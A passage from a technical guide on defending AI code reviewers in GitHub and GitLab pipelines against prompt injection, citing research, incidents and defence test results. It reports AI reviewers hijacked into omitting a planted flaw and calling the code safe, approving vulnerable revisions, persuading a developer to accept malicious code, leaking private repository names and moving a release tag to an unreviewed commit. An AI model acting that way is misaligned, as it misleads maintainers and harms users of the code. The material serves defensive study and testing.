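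A second model may detect an attack that the first one followed, but the attacker can shape the second model's input too. One attack is more likely to work on both models if they use the same engine. The checking model might also block a legitimate review that quotes an injection attempt to warn the maintainers.

Projects can replace or supplement the model with their own checks, and those need testing too. In April 2026, one of GitHub's sample scripts checked output with Llama Guard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, and let the output through if Llama Guard's answer contained the word "safe". Since "unsafe" contains "safe", the script would have approved text that Llama Guard had correctly flagged.

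The check can still be worth running, because an attacker who gets past it gains only what the other stages allow anyway.

### GitLab's reader and writer agents

GitLab recommends a different way to separate reading from writing, with two AI agents. A reader agent, whose tools can only read, produces an analysis. A writer agent turns the analysis into a professional comment and posts it with its only tool, which adds a note to a merge request.

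GitLab compares this with a single agent that can read files, post notes and edit the merge request. In the two-agent version, a hijacked reader writes whatever the attacker wants, including instructions for the writer, so having the reader paraphrase what it has read is only a prompt-level limit. GitLab's diagram is too optimistic because it shows the paraphrase keeping an injection from ever reaching the writer, with damage only to the quality of the analysis. GitLab's sample prompt for the writer also has a field for "merge request details", and if those include the title or description, the writer reads the contributor's own words too.

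Even a hijacked writer can't edit the merge request or read a file, because the harness gives it no tool for doing so. But the sample configuration doesn't fix which merge request the note goes to or check the note's text for quick actions.

The split also doesn't stop leaks. The reader still has the single agent's file-reading tool. If that tool can reach a token or a private file, a hijacked reader can copy the contents into its analysis, and the writer may post them.

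The dual-LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, separates the models more strictly. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools. A privileged model has the tools but never sees that text or anything the quarantined model writes. Ordinary code stores the quarantined model's answer under a label, and the privileged model refers to it only by that label. On a merge request, the privileged model might decide to post "answer 1" as a comment, and the code would then insert the text. An attacker who controls the quarantined model can choose what the comment says, but can't use it to give the privileged model instructions.

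*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes six designs, including the dual-LLM pattern. All of them follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any consequential action. The designs achieve this by restricting what the agent can do, so they suit agents with a specific job better than general assistants.

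A merge-request reviewer has a very specific job. It always posts one review to one place, so the privileged model would have nothing to decide. The example project can replace that model with the publisher step and keep only the quarantined one. This costs less than GitLab's design, which makes a second model call on every review, and it leaves no second model for an attacker to hijack.

The one advantage of GitLab's writer is that it can turn rough notes into a readable comment. A project that wants this can run both agents in the review job and pass the writer's text to a publisher step, without giving either agent a tool for posting.

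### Who can see what the reviewer writes

The maintainers also have to decide who should see the review. A smaller audience gives an attacker less information, but it may leave out the contributor.

| Where the review goes | Does the contributor get it? | What the attacker can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Public comment | Yes | Everything in the review, and whether an attack worked |
| Note for project members | No | Nothing directly, but an image in the note might send data out |
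| Somewhere off the platform | Only if someone passes it on | Nothing, unless someone posts it |

A members-only note takes away the attacker's easiest way to collect stolen data and to improve an attack between attempts. But links and images are riskier there than in a public comment, because the note may contain things the attacker can't otherwise read. If a member's browser loads an image from the attacker's server, the private note can leak the way the code did in the Duo attack. The note's readers also have more power over the project than most readers of a public comment, so a misleading instruction could do more damage.

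GitLab's *Automated MR Security Reviewer* describes a trial in which GitLab uses an AI system for its own security reviews. The system looks for vulnerabilities and posts its findings as an internal note. Keeping the note private makes sense because a public comment could alert attackers to a flaw before anyone has fixed it. GitLab tells its staff to check every finding and not to block or merge a change based on the AI system's findings alone.

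However, the system writes to more than the note. It adds a label when it starts, replaces it with another when it finishes, and posts a comment confirming that the review has begun. That comment opens a discussion thread that someone must resolve before GitLab allows the change to be merged, and the reviewer can't resolve it itself. GitLab lists the thread as a known limitation. If the system crashes, the first label stays in place and prevents another review until someone removes it. Both problems can happen without an attacker. Because other parts of the platform react to the comment and the labels, maintainers should count each one as a separate write target.

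Some developers would rather keep AI reviews off the platform altogether. The developers of GHC, the main Haskell compiler, discussed this in July 2026. Jakobi, in *LLM-generated code review as a service*, offered to run a model on merge requests when asked and paste the results into comments by hand. Zubin Duggal opposed this and proposed banning purely autonomous systems from posting on GHC's GitLab site without advance clearance. Duggal worried about bots replying to bots, and about hidden text that could make a model spam the site or edit and delete earlier comments.

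Cheng Shao pointed out that Jakobi wasn't proposing an automatic bot, but still wanted the reviews to go somewhere else, such as a chat channel. Shao found AI reviews useful in private work, but objected that they contained too little useful information for their length and could distract human reviewers, an objection that would apply even to a model nobody could hijack.

Having a person paste the review keeps the model away from the token, and the person chooses the right merge request. It doesn't protect against the attack on PR-Agent, though. Jakobi promised to post the model's words unedited, so a quick action in the text could run with Jakobi's own rights. If the person pastes the review without reading it, nobody checks the content before it is posted.

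Jakobi (2026) later chose to save each report as a snippet, a separate GitLab page for sharing text, and post only a link to it. This also helps with security, because the model's text no longer goes into a merge request comment, which GitLab would scan for commands. Jakobi described the tool as made for a "high-trust" environment and asked anyone experimenting with prompt injection to use their own machine.

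That works for a small group of developers who know one another, but the example project reviews changes from strangers. Its maintainers want those strangers to see the review and fix their own mistakes before a maintainer spends time on the change. The maintainers therefore choose a public comment, which is safe from leaks because the reviewer reads only public files.

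## What a hijacked reviewer can still do

If an attacker hijacks the example project's reviewer, it can still read the merge request and the library's public files, choose the words of one plain comment, and spend some of the model account's balance. The maintainers can't remove any of these abilities, because the reviewer needs all three to write a review. Access rules also can't distinguish a true review from a false one, because both are short lists of findings in the right format on the right merge request.

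The controls that remain limit how much a false review or a wasted model request can affect the project.

| Harm | Control that applies | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A review that leaves out a flaw | A maintainer decides what to merge, with help from a second, independent check | Both can miss the flaw |
| An approval that counts towards merging | Only approvals from people count | A person can approve without reading |
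| A comment that misleads its readers | A fixed label, and maintainers who check claims against the code | A persuasive comment can still win someone over |
| A large model bill | Limits on the size, length and number of reviews, and a budget | An attacker can use up the allowance, leaving none for others |
| A leak of material the reviewer may read | Letting it read only what every reader of the comment may read | On a private project, the maintainers may misjudge who reads the comments |

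### A finding that disappears

Isbarov and colleagues planted the flaw in a module that protects a website against forged requests. The module uses Python's ordinary equality operator to compare the secret token sent with each request to the correct one. That operator can stop at the first difference, so a guess with more correct characters at the start may take slightly longer to fail. Someone who times many guesses may be able to work out the token piece by piece. The usual remedy is a comparison function that takes the same time for any guess. The planted code included a false note that its comparison already worked this way.

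Claude caught this flaw when there was no instruction file. It did not report the flaw when a file contained instructions not to flag comparison operators in security code, on the grounds that a separate security team reviewed those modules. Instead, Claude said the code handled token comparison appropriately and raised only issues unrelated to security. That is worse than having no review, because a maintainer who reads it will think somebody has checked the token comparison.

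The example project keeps contributors' instruction files out of the reviewer's folder, which closes this route. But the reviewer still has to read the description, and a false audit notice there caused three of the nine models to miss the same flaw. Isbarov and colleagues found that taking away a reviewer's power to merge did not make its reviews more truthful.

### The same code with a different story

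An attacker can also get a false review by lying about the change, without giving the model any instructions. *SEVRA-BENCH* (Melo, Fogliato and colleagues, 2026) reversed 150 real security fixes, restoring the original vulnerability in each case. It presented every reversed fix with 15 different cover stories, such as a routine clean-up, an urgent repair or a change that someone had already approved. Eight models decided whether to approve the changes. The prompt asked for an ordinary review and did not mention security.

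The most effective stories relied on claims the model couldn't check. A model could look for tests that a description mentioned and find none, but weaker models tended to believe a description that cited a nonexistent earlier review. Several of them rejected fewer than 35% of the merge requests that claimed prior approval or a need to stay compatible with other software. GLM-5, a mid-ranking model in this test, was also most vulnerable to claims of prior approval. But when the changes it had let through this way came with other stories, it rejected more than 80% of them.

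Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 resisted the attacks much better, though plausible engineering explanations still sometimes persuaded GPT-5.5. The rates overstate how often an average attack would work, because Melo and colleagues kept only the 1,062 of 2,250 merge requests that had fooled at least one of two cheap models.

They recommend that a reviewer first list what the merge request claims and then test each claim against the code, the tests and the project's history. In the example project, ordinary code could do part of this, such as checking whether a cited merge request exists and who approved it. The project could also run a second review of the diff without the title or description. The GLM-5 result suggests that this would catch some attacks, at roughly twice the cost.

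An attacker can also forge a commit's author, because Git lets anyone enter any name and email address. SC Media reports a demonstration by Manifold Security in which a reviewer built on Claude accepted malicious code because the commit seemed to come from a trusted developer. The example project's fetch job leaves out commit authors. If the maintainers ever want the model to know who wrote a change, they should take the account name from GitHub.

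### Revising until the reviewer approves

The most troubling result is in *Adaptive Code Revision Attacks on AI Pull Request Reviewers* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which studies an attacker who does what the reviewer asks while keeping the code exploitable. The attack uses no injection or false story.

They started with 159 published vulnerabilities from 132 projects and obtained or wrote a working exploit for each. One AI agent, Claude Code running Sonnet 5, played the attacker. Another played the reviewer, and could run the code as well as read it. Each attack went as follows:

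1. The attacker submits a change that puts an old vulnerability back, with a neutral description.
2. The reviewer approves it or asks for changes, saying where the problem is and why it matters.
3. The attacker fixes what the reviewer complained about and looks for a way to keep the vulnerability.
4. A third agent confirms that an exploit still works on the new version, and that the original developers' fix would have blocked it.
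5. The attacker submits the new version. The exchange ends when the reviewer approves, or after five rounds.

In one case, the project was a package for serving files over the web. The reviewer noticed that requests could reach files in neighbouring folders, and the attacker added the missing check. The reviewer tested the check, saw that it worked and approved the merge request. But the package still followed symbolic links, files that point to other files, so an attacker could use one to read files outside the permitted folder.

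The attack succeeded on 33 of the 159 vulnerabilities (20.8%) with Sonnet 5 as the reviewer and on 25 (15.7%) with GPT-5.5. The best of three earlier attacks, which changed only descriptions or code comments, succeeded on 13 and 2, respectively. Ten of the 33 successes came on the first submission, before the attacker had any feedback, so those were ordinary misses. Allowing the attacker to also rewrite the description and reply to the reviewer raised the total to 70 (44.0%).

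#### How much the explanations help

Gong and colleagues repeated the experiment with less feedback. An attacker who learned only whether the reviewer had approved succeeded on 19 vulnerabilities (11.9%), and one who also learned the location of the problem succeeded on 25 (15.7%). The researchers advise giving full explanations for ordinary problems and withholding locations and explanations once a security problem appears.

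Following that advice would hurt the example project, whose maintainers want newcomers to fix their own mistakes. Gong and colleagues cite an earlier study, *SWE-Review*, in which coding agents revised 100 rejected patches. The agents resolved the issue 21% of the time when given an explanation and 8% when given only a verdict. Across these two different experiments, withholding explanations cut legitimate repairs by about 62% and successful attacks by about 42%. If the reviewer suddenly refused to explain, an attacker would also learn that it had found something serious. The maintainers therefore keep the explanations and look for a better check.

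#### Five stricter reviews

The researchers tested five other review methods on the 33 vulnerabilities where the attack had beaten Sonnet 5. All except the Fable 5.1 review used Sonnet 5, and the attacker again had five rounds to adapt.

| Review | Attacks stopped, out of 33 | Cost of reviewing all 33 |
|---|---|---|
| Original review | 0 | $12 |
| Same prompt, with the newer model Fable 5.1 | 18 | $96 |
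| Static analysis, with no approval while a confirmed warning remains | 20 | $50 |
| Fresh inspection of the whole change in every round | 22 | $53 |
| Check that the revision removes the root cause | 23 | $52 |
| Running a known exploit before approving | 29 | $73 |

Static analysis uses a program to look for likely bugs in code without running that code. The last row is an ideal case, since maintainers don't normally have an exploit for a flaw that nobody has found yet. None of the reviews rejected the original developers' fixes for the same 33 vulnerabilities, so in this small test the extra strictness did not block good code.

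Checking the root cause cost about $1.58 per merge request, compared with 36 cents for the original review. The check still missed ten attacks, sometimes because the reviewer tested for the wrong problem. In one package, the reviewer tested whether an attacker could alter shared objects, but the real flaw let an attacker crash the program.

Some of the improvement may be luck. The researchers picked these 33 attacks because the original review had accepted them, and they did not rerun that review to see how many it would catch the second time. It might have caught quite a few. When they let the attacker reply to the reviewer as well, 16 of the 33 attacks failed, even though the attacker kept all its earlier options. They also didn't test the stricter reviews on the 126 vulnerabilities where the attack had failed, and a stricter review might have let some of those through.

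Different checks caught different attacks, and each of the 33 attacks was caught by at least one of the five. This supports adding a check that works differently from the first, instead of paying for a better model to do the same job. A second model of the same general kind helps less. Releasebot's *GitHub Release Notes*, which reproduces GitHub's announcements, reports that a combined review by two models, at $3 per merge request, caught 66.2% of critical bugs in a benchmark, up from 61.3% before. The benchmark had no attacker trying to fool both models.

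The example project adds static analysis to its test job, which has no secrets, and asks the reviewer to look for root causes. Its reviewer can't run code, so it may do worse than the reviewers in the study. A maintainer still has to read the change.

### Approval as a privilege

On GitHub, a reviewer can submit a review as a comment, a request for changes or an approval. A project can block merges until a change has a certain number of approvals. If a hijacked reviewer's approval counts towards that number, a stranger can satisfy part of the rule that protects the main branch. Hackerbot-claw tried to get a false approval from the AI reviewer it attacked.

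Until September 1, 2026, Copilot's reviews couldn't count towards merging. Microsoft's *Using Copilot as a reviewer in GitHub.com* describes this older arrangement, in which Copilot only advises and people give the final sign-off. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) describes the new one. Every Copilot review now includes an assessment of whether the change is ready to approve. That assessment doesn't count towards merging, but administrators can allow Copilot to submit a real approval, which does.

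The feature is in public preview and off by default. Administrators can control it for a whole enterprise, an organisation or a single repository, and a repository's administrators can choose which file paths Copilot may approve. If someone pushes new commits, GitHub dismisses the approval, as it would a person's.

Anthropic followed with Claude Approvals, part of the Claude Ship toolset it launched on November 23 (Cornelißen, 2026, *Claude Ship*). Each project's policy file sets how many people must approve a change to each path and where Claude may approve. Claude reads the policy from the default branch, so a contributor can't relax it in the merge request under review.

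#### The case for letting AI approve

The main reason is speed, since AI agents now write code faster than people can read it, and a small documentation fix may wait days for a busy maintainer. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) describes a team at Anthropic that tries to spend as little human time on review as it can without causing more reverted changes or incidents.

Human review is imperfect too. Melo and colleagues cite research in which human reviewers raised security concerns that developers acknowledged but never fixed. In one case, a reviewer suspected a change would leak sensitive data, but the developer talked them out of it. An AI reviewer at least reads every line of the hundredth merge request, as it did with the first. If maintainers approve most small changes after a glance, an AI's approval might be at least as safe as theirs.

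#### The case against

An attacker can privately test a change against the same model the reviewer uses until it approves. In the main experiment by Gong and colleagues, all model use, including the reviewer's, cost $421, or about $13 for each vulnerability that got through. An attacker can't practise this way on a maintainer, who might question why the same person kept resubmitting a suspicious change.

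The Claude Code team's measure is also less useful for a public project. Reversed changes and incidents reveal ordinary mistakes fairly quickly, but someone who plants a vulnerability wants it to go unnoticed for as long as possible. The team mostly reviews work by colleagues and their agents, while the example project reviews work by strangers.

According to GitHub, Copilot reads a project's instruction files from the branch that contains the proposed changes, so that people can test new instructions before merging them. If a project lets Copilot approve merge requests, anyone who can change those files in a merge request may be able to influence whether Copilot approves it.

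Settings can also interact in ways that nobody intended. Anthropic's *Claude Approvals* lists several ways for a change to merge when nobody except its author has looked at it:

- The project never made the Claude Approvals check compulsory in GitHub.
- The policy asks for one person, and the author counts as that person.
- GitHub requires one approval, and Claude's approval is the one it counts.
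- The policy lets Claude approve without first requiring a code review, so nothing has reviewed the change at all.

#### Keeping the decision with people

Limits on file paths are structural, but someone has to choose the paths well. For example, a project might let AI approve documentation changes and forget that CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md, which guide later reviews, look like documentation. In *Claude Approvals*, Mawer (2026) criticises Anthropic's permissive starter policy for leaving such files unguarded.

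Mawer's suggestion to let an AI classifier add reviewers but never remove them is a good general rule. Suppose every change needs one maintainer's approval and the classifier can ask for a second. An attacker who controls the classifier can stop it from asking, but the change still needs the first approval. If the classifier could instead waive the first approval for changes it considered safe, an attacker who fooled it would face no human check.

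The example project gives its AI reviewer no power to approve merge requests. GitHub's *Required reviewer rule is now generally available* (2026) describes a setting that can require approvals from a named team for chosen files and branches. The maintainers apply this rule to every file on the main branch and include only people in the team. The publish job's token could technically approve merge requests, so the rule also protects the project if someone later introduces a mistake into that job.

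### Comments that mislead maintainers

People still make the decision, so an attacker has a reason to deceive them. A hijacked reviewer might call a dangerous change harmless, explain away a failing test, or tell a maintainer to run a command before merging. The publisher step removes links and formatting, but it can't check whether a sentence is true.

A reviewer's explanation can persuade a developer to accept malicious code. Checkmarx describes a test in which Claude Code wrongly approved a malicious package. A developer questioned the result, but Claude's explanation convinced them, and the malicious code went in. The test shows that a person who relies on the reviewer's explanation isn't an independent check. It was a single demonstration by a company that sells tools for finding flaws in code, and it doesn't show how often developers are persuaded.

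The risk is greater when a comment can turn into code. Copilot's reviews often include suggested changes that a developer can accept in a few clicks. A "Fix with Copilot" button also starts a draft comment asking a second agent to act on the feedback, and that agent can commit code directly to the merge request. An attacker might submit a harmless change and have the hijacked reviewer propose the harmful line as an improvement. A maintainer may read that line less carefully than one from a stranger because it seems to come from the project's own tool.

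The example project's comments are plain text, so they have no such buttons. A maintainer could still paste a finding into a coding agent on their own computer, where the agent may have a shell and the maintainer's credentials. This could let a hijacked reviewer reach the kind of machine that the project has kept it away from. Maintainers should find the problem in the code themselves, then describe it to the agent in their own words.

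The publisher step can help by starting every comment with a fixed sentence saying that an AI wrote the review after reading the contributor's text and that the review may be wrong. The maintainers also agree to read the diff before the review, so that they form their own view, and never to run a command because a review suggests it. People forget such habits when they are busy. The static analysis results appear in a place the reviewer can't write to, so a maintainer can see when the results conflict with the review.

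### Running up the model bill

Every review costs money, and on a public project a stranger can start one for nothing. Isbarov and colleagues measured what an attacker could make a project spend with a single merge request. They filled the description to GitHub's limit of 65,536 characters, which comes to about 22,100 tokens (the pieces of text by which providers charge), and asked for the longest possible answer. At Claude Opus 4.7's prices, the arithmetic for a single request is:

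- Input: 22,100 tokens at $5 per million, or $0.11.
- Output: 32,000 tokens at $25 per million, or $0.80.

That makes $0.91, but the real cost was $1.11, because the harness resends the whole conversation with each new step the model takes. Even when the model refused to cooperate, the project paid $0.32 for the input. A hundred such merge requests would cost between $32 and $111 and use 400 minutes of GitHub Actions time. The researchers extrapolated these totals from single runs, and GitHub might slow or block a real campaign before it reached a hundred merge requests.

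The attack worked on every model tested, including Opus 4.7, which had resisted all the other attacks. The attack is only a request to be thorough, so it is hard to distinguish from a normal request. Removing tools didn't help, because the project pays for the text the model generates whether or not the model uses a tool.

Most projects could absorb a bill of $111. But if every push starts another review, an attacker can increase the bill without opening new merge requests. One push a minute for a day would cost about $1,600 at the same price per review. Large diffs could cost more, because the limit on descriptions doesn't apply to them.

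Hosted reviewers have similar costs. Copilot can now review very large merge requests and ones opened by bots, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026). If an organisation has turned on reviews for people without a Copilot licence, GitHub bills it directly for reviews of the bots' merge requests. GitHub says Copilot's reviews have also used GitHub Actions minutes since June 2026.

#### Setting a ceiling

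The maintainers can calculate the most that one review could cost. If the proxy allows *n* requests, each with at most *I* input tokens and *O* output tokens, the cost can't exceed

*n* × (*I* × input price + *O* × output price).

The example project allows six requests per review, each with up to 30,000 input tokens and 3,000 output tokens. At the prices above, a review costs at most 6 × ($0.15 + $0.075), or $1.35. The project also allows only 20 reviews a day, so it can't spend more than $27 a day however many merge requests arrive.

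The proxy can enforce the limits for one review, but it disappears when the job ends, so it can't count reviews across a day. The fetch job counts them by looking up the workflow's recent runs before it lets a review start, and it allows each account three reviews a day. It also cancels an older review when a contributor pushes again. As a backstop, the maintainers set a monthly spending limit on the reviewer's own model key, if the provider offers one.

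When a merge request is too large, the publisher posts a fixed message saying that it has had no automatic review. The project doesn't truncate the diff, since that would let an attacker hide a flaw past the cutoff.

These limits control spending, but an attacker with seven accounts could still use up all 20 reviews each morning, leaving none for honest contributors until the next day. The maintainers could reserve some reviews for people whose work they have merged before, though that wouldn't help newcomers. They may have to review by hand until GitHub removes the attacker's accounts.

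Isbarov and colleagues also suggest an attack on the key itself, which they did not test. An attacker could repeatedly submit material that breaks the model provider's content rules until the provider slows or suspends the project's key. Reviews would then stop, and maintainers might mistake the failures for a technical fault. Giving the reviewer its own key keeps such a suspension from affecting the project's other tools, unless the provider acts against the whole account.

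### Leaking what the reviewer may read

The example project's reviewer reads only public files, but a reviewer that can also read private files can leak them even if the machine holds no credentials.

Isbarov and colleagues tested a workflow in which anyone could make Cline's agent read an issue by mentioning the agent in a comment on that issue. They wrote an issue that looked like a routine diagnostic request and asked for a list of the owner's private repositories. The agent, running on gpt-4o-mini, published the list in all five attempts. Claude and Gemini models refused similar requests in other workflows. Leaking the names of repositories is less serious than leaking their files, but the names could reveal an unannounced product or a customer.

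With a hosted reviewer, it can be hard to know what the model may read. Copilot's reviews can use two tool servers by default, one for GitHub and one that controls a web browser, plus any others the project has connected. GitHub notes that Copilot is more likely to consult these servers when a merge request's description mentions something they hold, such as an issue number. The contributor writes that description, so a stranger can influence what Copilot looks up. Administrators can turn these tools off for reviews. In June, GitHub (2026) also added a setting that excludes chosen paths from Copilot's reviews, which works as long as administrators list every sensitive path.

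Rate limits reduce this harm only when the material is long. The example project's publisher allows up to 14,000 characters of the model's text in a comment. On a private project with the same limits, 20 reviews a day could leak 280,000 characters, or several thousand lines of code. A limit of one review a day would cut that to 14,000 characters, but a customer's name or the details of an unfixed vulnerability would still fit in the first comment.

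## Testing the finished design

The example project's design depends on many assumptions about other people's software, such as that the harness refuses to open files outside its folder. The maintainers test these assumptions before they let strangers start the reviewer:

1. Read the workflow and list what it grants to each job.
2. Run static checkers on it.
3. Plant harmless marker credentials and search for them everywhere the reviewer's output can go.
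4. Replace the model with a script that tries every action, permitted or forbidden.
5. Repeat all of this after each update.

### Listing the grants

For each job, the maintainers list the trigger, token permissions, secrets, files it passes on and any tools it gives a model. They then compare this list with the log of a real run, because a workflow file can leave things out. For example, if the file doesn't list token permissions, the repository's settings determine them. GitHub prints the actual permissions at the start of each job's log.

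OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security advice, recommends in its *GitHub Actions Security Cheat Sheet* that repositories default to read-only access and that the workflow file add other permissions only where a job needs them. If someone forgets to list permissions, the job then gets only read access, so the mistake does little harm.

The maintainers also have to write down what each secret gives access to, because a workflow file contains only the secret's name. Neither a reader nor a checking program could tell from the original file that the organisation token gave access to 12 private repositories.

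### Static checkers

A static checker scans a workflow file for mistakes without running it. GitHub uses three open-source checkers for its Agentic Workflows. Actionlint finds errors in the workflow and in the shell and Python code inside it. Zizmor checks for security flaws, and poutine for supply-chain risks such as unsafe third-party actions. A project that uses Agentic Workflows can run all three with `gh aw compile --actionlint --zizmor --poutine`. The example project has to run each one separately.

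Zizmor is the most useful of the three here. It has audits for dangerous triggers, excessive permissions, cache poisoning and tokens that the checkout step saves. The example's starting configuration had several of these problems.

Zizmor will also flag the finished design, because it still uses `pull_request_target`. Zizmor's *Audit Rules* says that such triggers can be hard to replace. It recommends deciding case by case and never running a contributor's code in the privileged workflow. The example project follows that advice, so its maintainers can record an exception. Zizmor's configuration file can exclude one line or a whole workflow file from an audit. The maintainers exclude only the line with the trigger, because a wider exception could hide a later mistake.

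CodeQL, GitHub's static analysis engine, can also find vulnerabilities in workflow files and is free for public repositories. In July 2026 it gained a check for prompt injection in JavaScript and TypeScript programs, according to GitHub's announcement of CodeQL 2.26.0. The check could help if the maintainers wrote their harness in one of those languages.

GitHub has two newer features that are easily confused. According to GitHub's *AI Scan for pull requests*, "AI applications scanning" looks for risks such as indirect prompt injection in AI applications and agents, so this is the one to use on a reviewer's code. "AI Scan for pull requests" uses AI to look for ordinary vulnerabilities in languages that CodeQL doesn't cover, such as PHP and shell scripts. Each feature has to be turned on separately.

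GitHub's AI Scan for pull requests became generally available on October 15 (*AI Scan for pull requests generally available*, 2026). It can't replace the example project's reviewer because it skips merge requests from forks and its findings can't block a merge. It could, however, check a maintainer's changes to a publisher step written as a shell script.

A scanner may well report that the reviewer is exposed to prompt injection. That is true of any program that gives strangers' text to a model, so the maintainers can't fix it without giving up the reviews. They can only make sure that a successful injection does little harm, and they have to run the system to check that.

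### Planting marker credentials

A marker is a made-up string that stands in for a credential but grants no access. The maintainers create a throwaway public repository with the same workflow, policies and settings as the real one, and replace each credential with a different marker. If a marker leaks, they know which credential would have leaked from the real repository.

They also put markers where a credential might end up by accident, such as the runner's home and temporary folders, the Git settings in the fetch job's copy of the library, and the environment of the program that starts the two containers.

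Then they search in two ways:

- **Inside the agent's container,** a small program reads every file and environment variable it can, including those of other processes. It should find no markers.
- **Outside the container,** another program searches the comment, the job logs, the artifacts, the caches and everything sent to the model's provider. The model key's marker should appear only where the proxy adds it to a request. GitHub replaces registered secrets with asterisks in logs, so asterisks in the review job's output also count as a leak.

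Isbarov and colleagues likewise use ordinary code to check for leaked credentials, because an injection can't talk such code into reporting a pass.

A search may find nothing because it is broken. To check for this, the maintainers put one extra marker in the library's files, where the reviewer is allowed to read it, and have the reviewer quote it. The marker should then appear in the comment. It must not look like a real key, or the publisher step will reject the whole review.

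### Replacing the model with a script

A test with a real model shows what an attack could do only if the model falls for it. To test this regardless of the model's behavior, the maintainers can make the proxy forward requests to a small test server instead of the model's provider. The server replies in the provider's format, but a script chooses the tool calls and the final review. The harness runs exactly as it normally would, and the maintainers don't pay for a model.

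The script first reads a permitted file and returns a normal review, to show that the test works. Then it tries to:

- read files outside the saved copy, using a full path, a path through the parent folder and a symbolic link;
- call a shell, a file-writing tool and a web tool, even though the harness offers none of them;
- continue past the sixth model request;
- return reviews with 21 findings, an extra field, a negative line number or too many characters;
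- name someone else's merge request as the destination;
- put a link, an image, a mention of another user and a line starting with a slash command into a finding.

The harness should refuse every forbidden tool call, and the proxy should refuse the seventh request. The publisher should post its fixed failure message when a review is malformed. It should turn links, images and commands into plain text and never write to another merge request.

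A separate test covers the case where an attacker has found a flaw in the harness and can run programs in its container. A program run there tries to contact an outside server, reach the service that controls containers, send the proxy a different model key, and turn on the provider's web search. All four attempts should fail.

These tests need far fewer repetitions than tests of a model, because a harness that blocks a file path under a fixed rule will normally block it again. Five refusals from a model are only weak evidence that it will refuse a sixth time.

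However, the script covers only the attempts its author thought of. An AI model can suggest more, as one did for Isbarov and colleagues, who ran every suggestion before reporting it. The script also can't show whether the reviews are any good, so the maintainers test that by running the real model on old merge requests with known bugs.

### Repeating the tests

The maintainers pin the harness to an exact version and run the tests whenever they propose to update it, because a new version might add a tool, read a new kind of instruction file or store a credential somewhere else. They also repeat the tests after editing the workflow or adding a secret to the repository.

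Platform changes are another reason to test again. GitHub plans to block pull_request_target by default in public repositories from December 2, 2026, which would stop any workflow that uses it without an exception. Security improvements can also leave gaps. The safer checkout step refuses a fork's code in privileged jobs, but GitHub notes that it still fetches code from an unrelated third-party repository if the workflow names one.

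The checkers change too. Zizmor's *Release Notes* lists a new audit for steps that install packages ad hoc and better recognition of workflows that disable caching. A workflow that passed last month may therefore get new warnings even if nobody has edited it.

### Why the tests must run on the real platform

Testing on a laptop with imitation tools could give badly wrong results, though it would be quicker. Isbarov and colleagues show how by comparing three simulators with live GitHub runs.

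Six of the ten attack tasks depended on things on a real runner, such as the token in Git's settings, the Gemini key in a process's environment or an instruction file that the harness trusts. Two relied on actions that the real system blocks: reading the token from a sandboxed shell's environment and sending data to an outside server. The other two were controls that a simulator could represent properly.

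Ten tasks, five models and two kinds of job gave 100 combinations, which the researchers call channels. They kept the 69 that all three simulators could run and that had a matching live result.

| Simulator | Worked live, predicted to work | Worked live, predicted to fail | Failed live, predicted to work | Failed live, predicted to fail | Agreement with live result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 4 | 10 | 8 | 47 | 73.9% |
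| InjecAgent | 0 | 14 | 0 | 55 | 79.7% |
| ToolEmu | 0 | 14 | 0 | 55 | 79.7% |

AgentDojo missed 10 of the 14 attacks that worked (71.4%). In some cases the model obeyed the attacker and ran a command to read the saved token, but the simulated shell had no token file and returned nothing, so the simulator recorded a failed attack. AgentDojo also predicted success for eight attacks that GitHub's sandbox or network rules blocked.

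InjecAgent and ToolEmu missed all 14 channels that worked because neither simulates a runner's files or environment variables. They still matched the real results more often than AgentDojo did, at 79.7%, because they predicted failure every time and 55 of the 69 channels did fail. A program that always printed "safe" would have scored the same. A maintainer choosing a test should check what share of the working attacks it finds.

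Isbarov and colleagues chose many of the tasks because they depend on runner state, so the miss rates don't apply to prompt injection in general. They also expect a simulator with realistic runner files to do better. But its author would have to know about each file in advance, and the maintainers run tests partly to find files they don't know about.

#### Testing from an outsider's account

The account that opens the test merge request matters too. Isbarov and colleagues tested a workflow in which Claude reads the logs of failed tests and repairs the code. Their merge request added a test whose error message contained instructions. In all five runs from the repository owner's account, Claude moved a release tag to an unreviewed commit, which would have delivered altered code to anyone relying on that tag.

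However, the job never started when the merge request came from an outsider's fork, because GitHub leaves forks' merge requests out of the event data that the workflow checks. The attack was dropped from the results because only someone who could already push to the repository could carry it out.

A reviewer that works on a maintainer's branch may have no model key on a stranger's merge request, so the example project runs its tests from a fork owned by an account with no rights in the throwaway repository. GitInject can automate much of this testing, and adding a workflow requires only the workflow file and a short description file.

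### What happened when researchers tested the defences

Isbarov and colleagues also measured how well common defences work on GitHub, using nine attacks and five ordinary review tasks. Three attacks used instruction files to steal credentials, and three used them to make the reviewer miss a flaw. Two more had the same goals but used the merge request's description, and the last was meant to run up the model bill. The ordinary tasks included finding vulnerable code, noticing missing tests and checking for outdated documentation. The researchers ran every attack and task five times under each configuration.

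| Configuration | Ordinary tasks completed | Successful attacks | What still succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 5/5 | 9/9 | Everything |
| Checkout step doesn't save its token | 5/5 | 6/9 | Four missed flaws, theft of the Gemini key, model bill |
| Restricted tools | 4/5 | 5/9 | Four missed flaws, model bill |
| Markdown files removed from the checkout | 4/5 | 3/9 | Theft and missed flaw through the description, model bill |
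| Reviews only for trusted authors | 4/5 | 0/9 | Nothing in this test |
| Reviewer can advise but not merge | 4/5 | 9/9 | Everything |
| Unsaved token, restricted tools and no Markdown files | 4/5 | 2/9 | Missed flaw through the description, model bill |
| The same three, plus trusted authors only | 3/5 | 0/9 | Nothing in this test |

Turning off the saved token was the only improvement without a drawback. It takes one line, so every project that uses the checkout step should consider it, whether or not the project has an AI reviewer.

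Restricting the tools stopped all four credential thefts, including the theft of the Gemini key. It also prevented the agent from completing one ordinary task, which needed a shell. That loss is acceptable for a public project, particularly if a separate job can run the tests. The researchers warn that an agent without a shell might still leave a malicious file for another program to run later, so the example project also removed every tool that can write files.

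Removing Markdown files stopped all six instruction-file attacks. This protection may not last, because harnesses also read other formats. Gemini CLI, for example, loads custom commands from TOML files, which the researchers did not test. Removing Markdown files also removes documentation that the reviewer may need.

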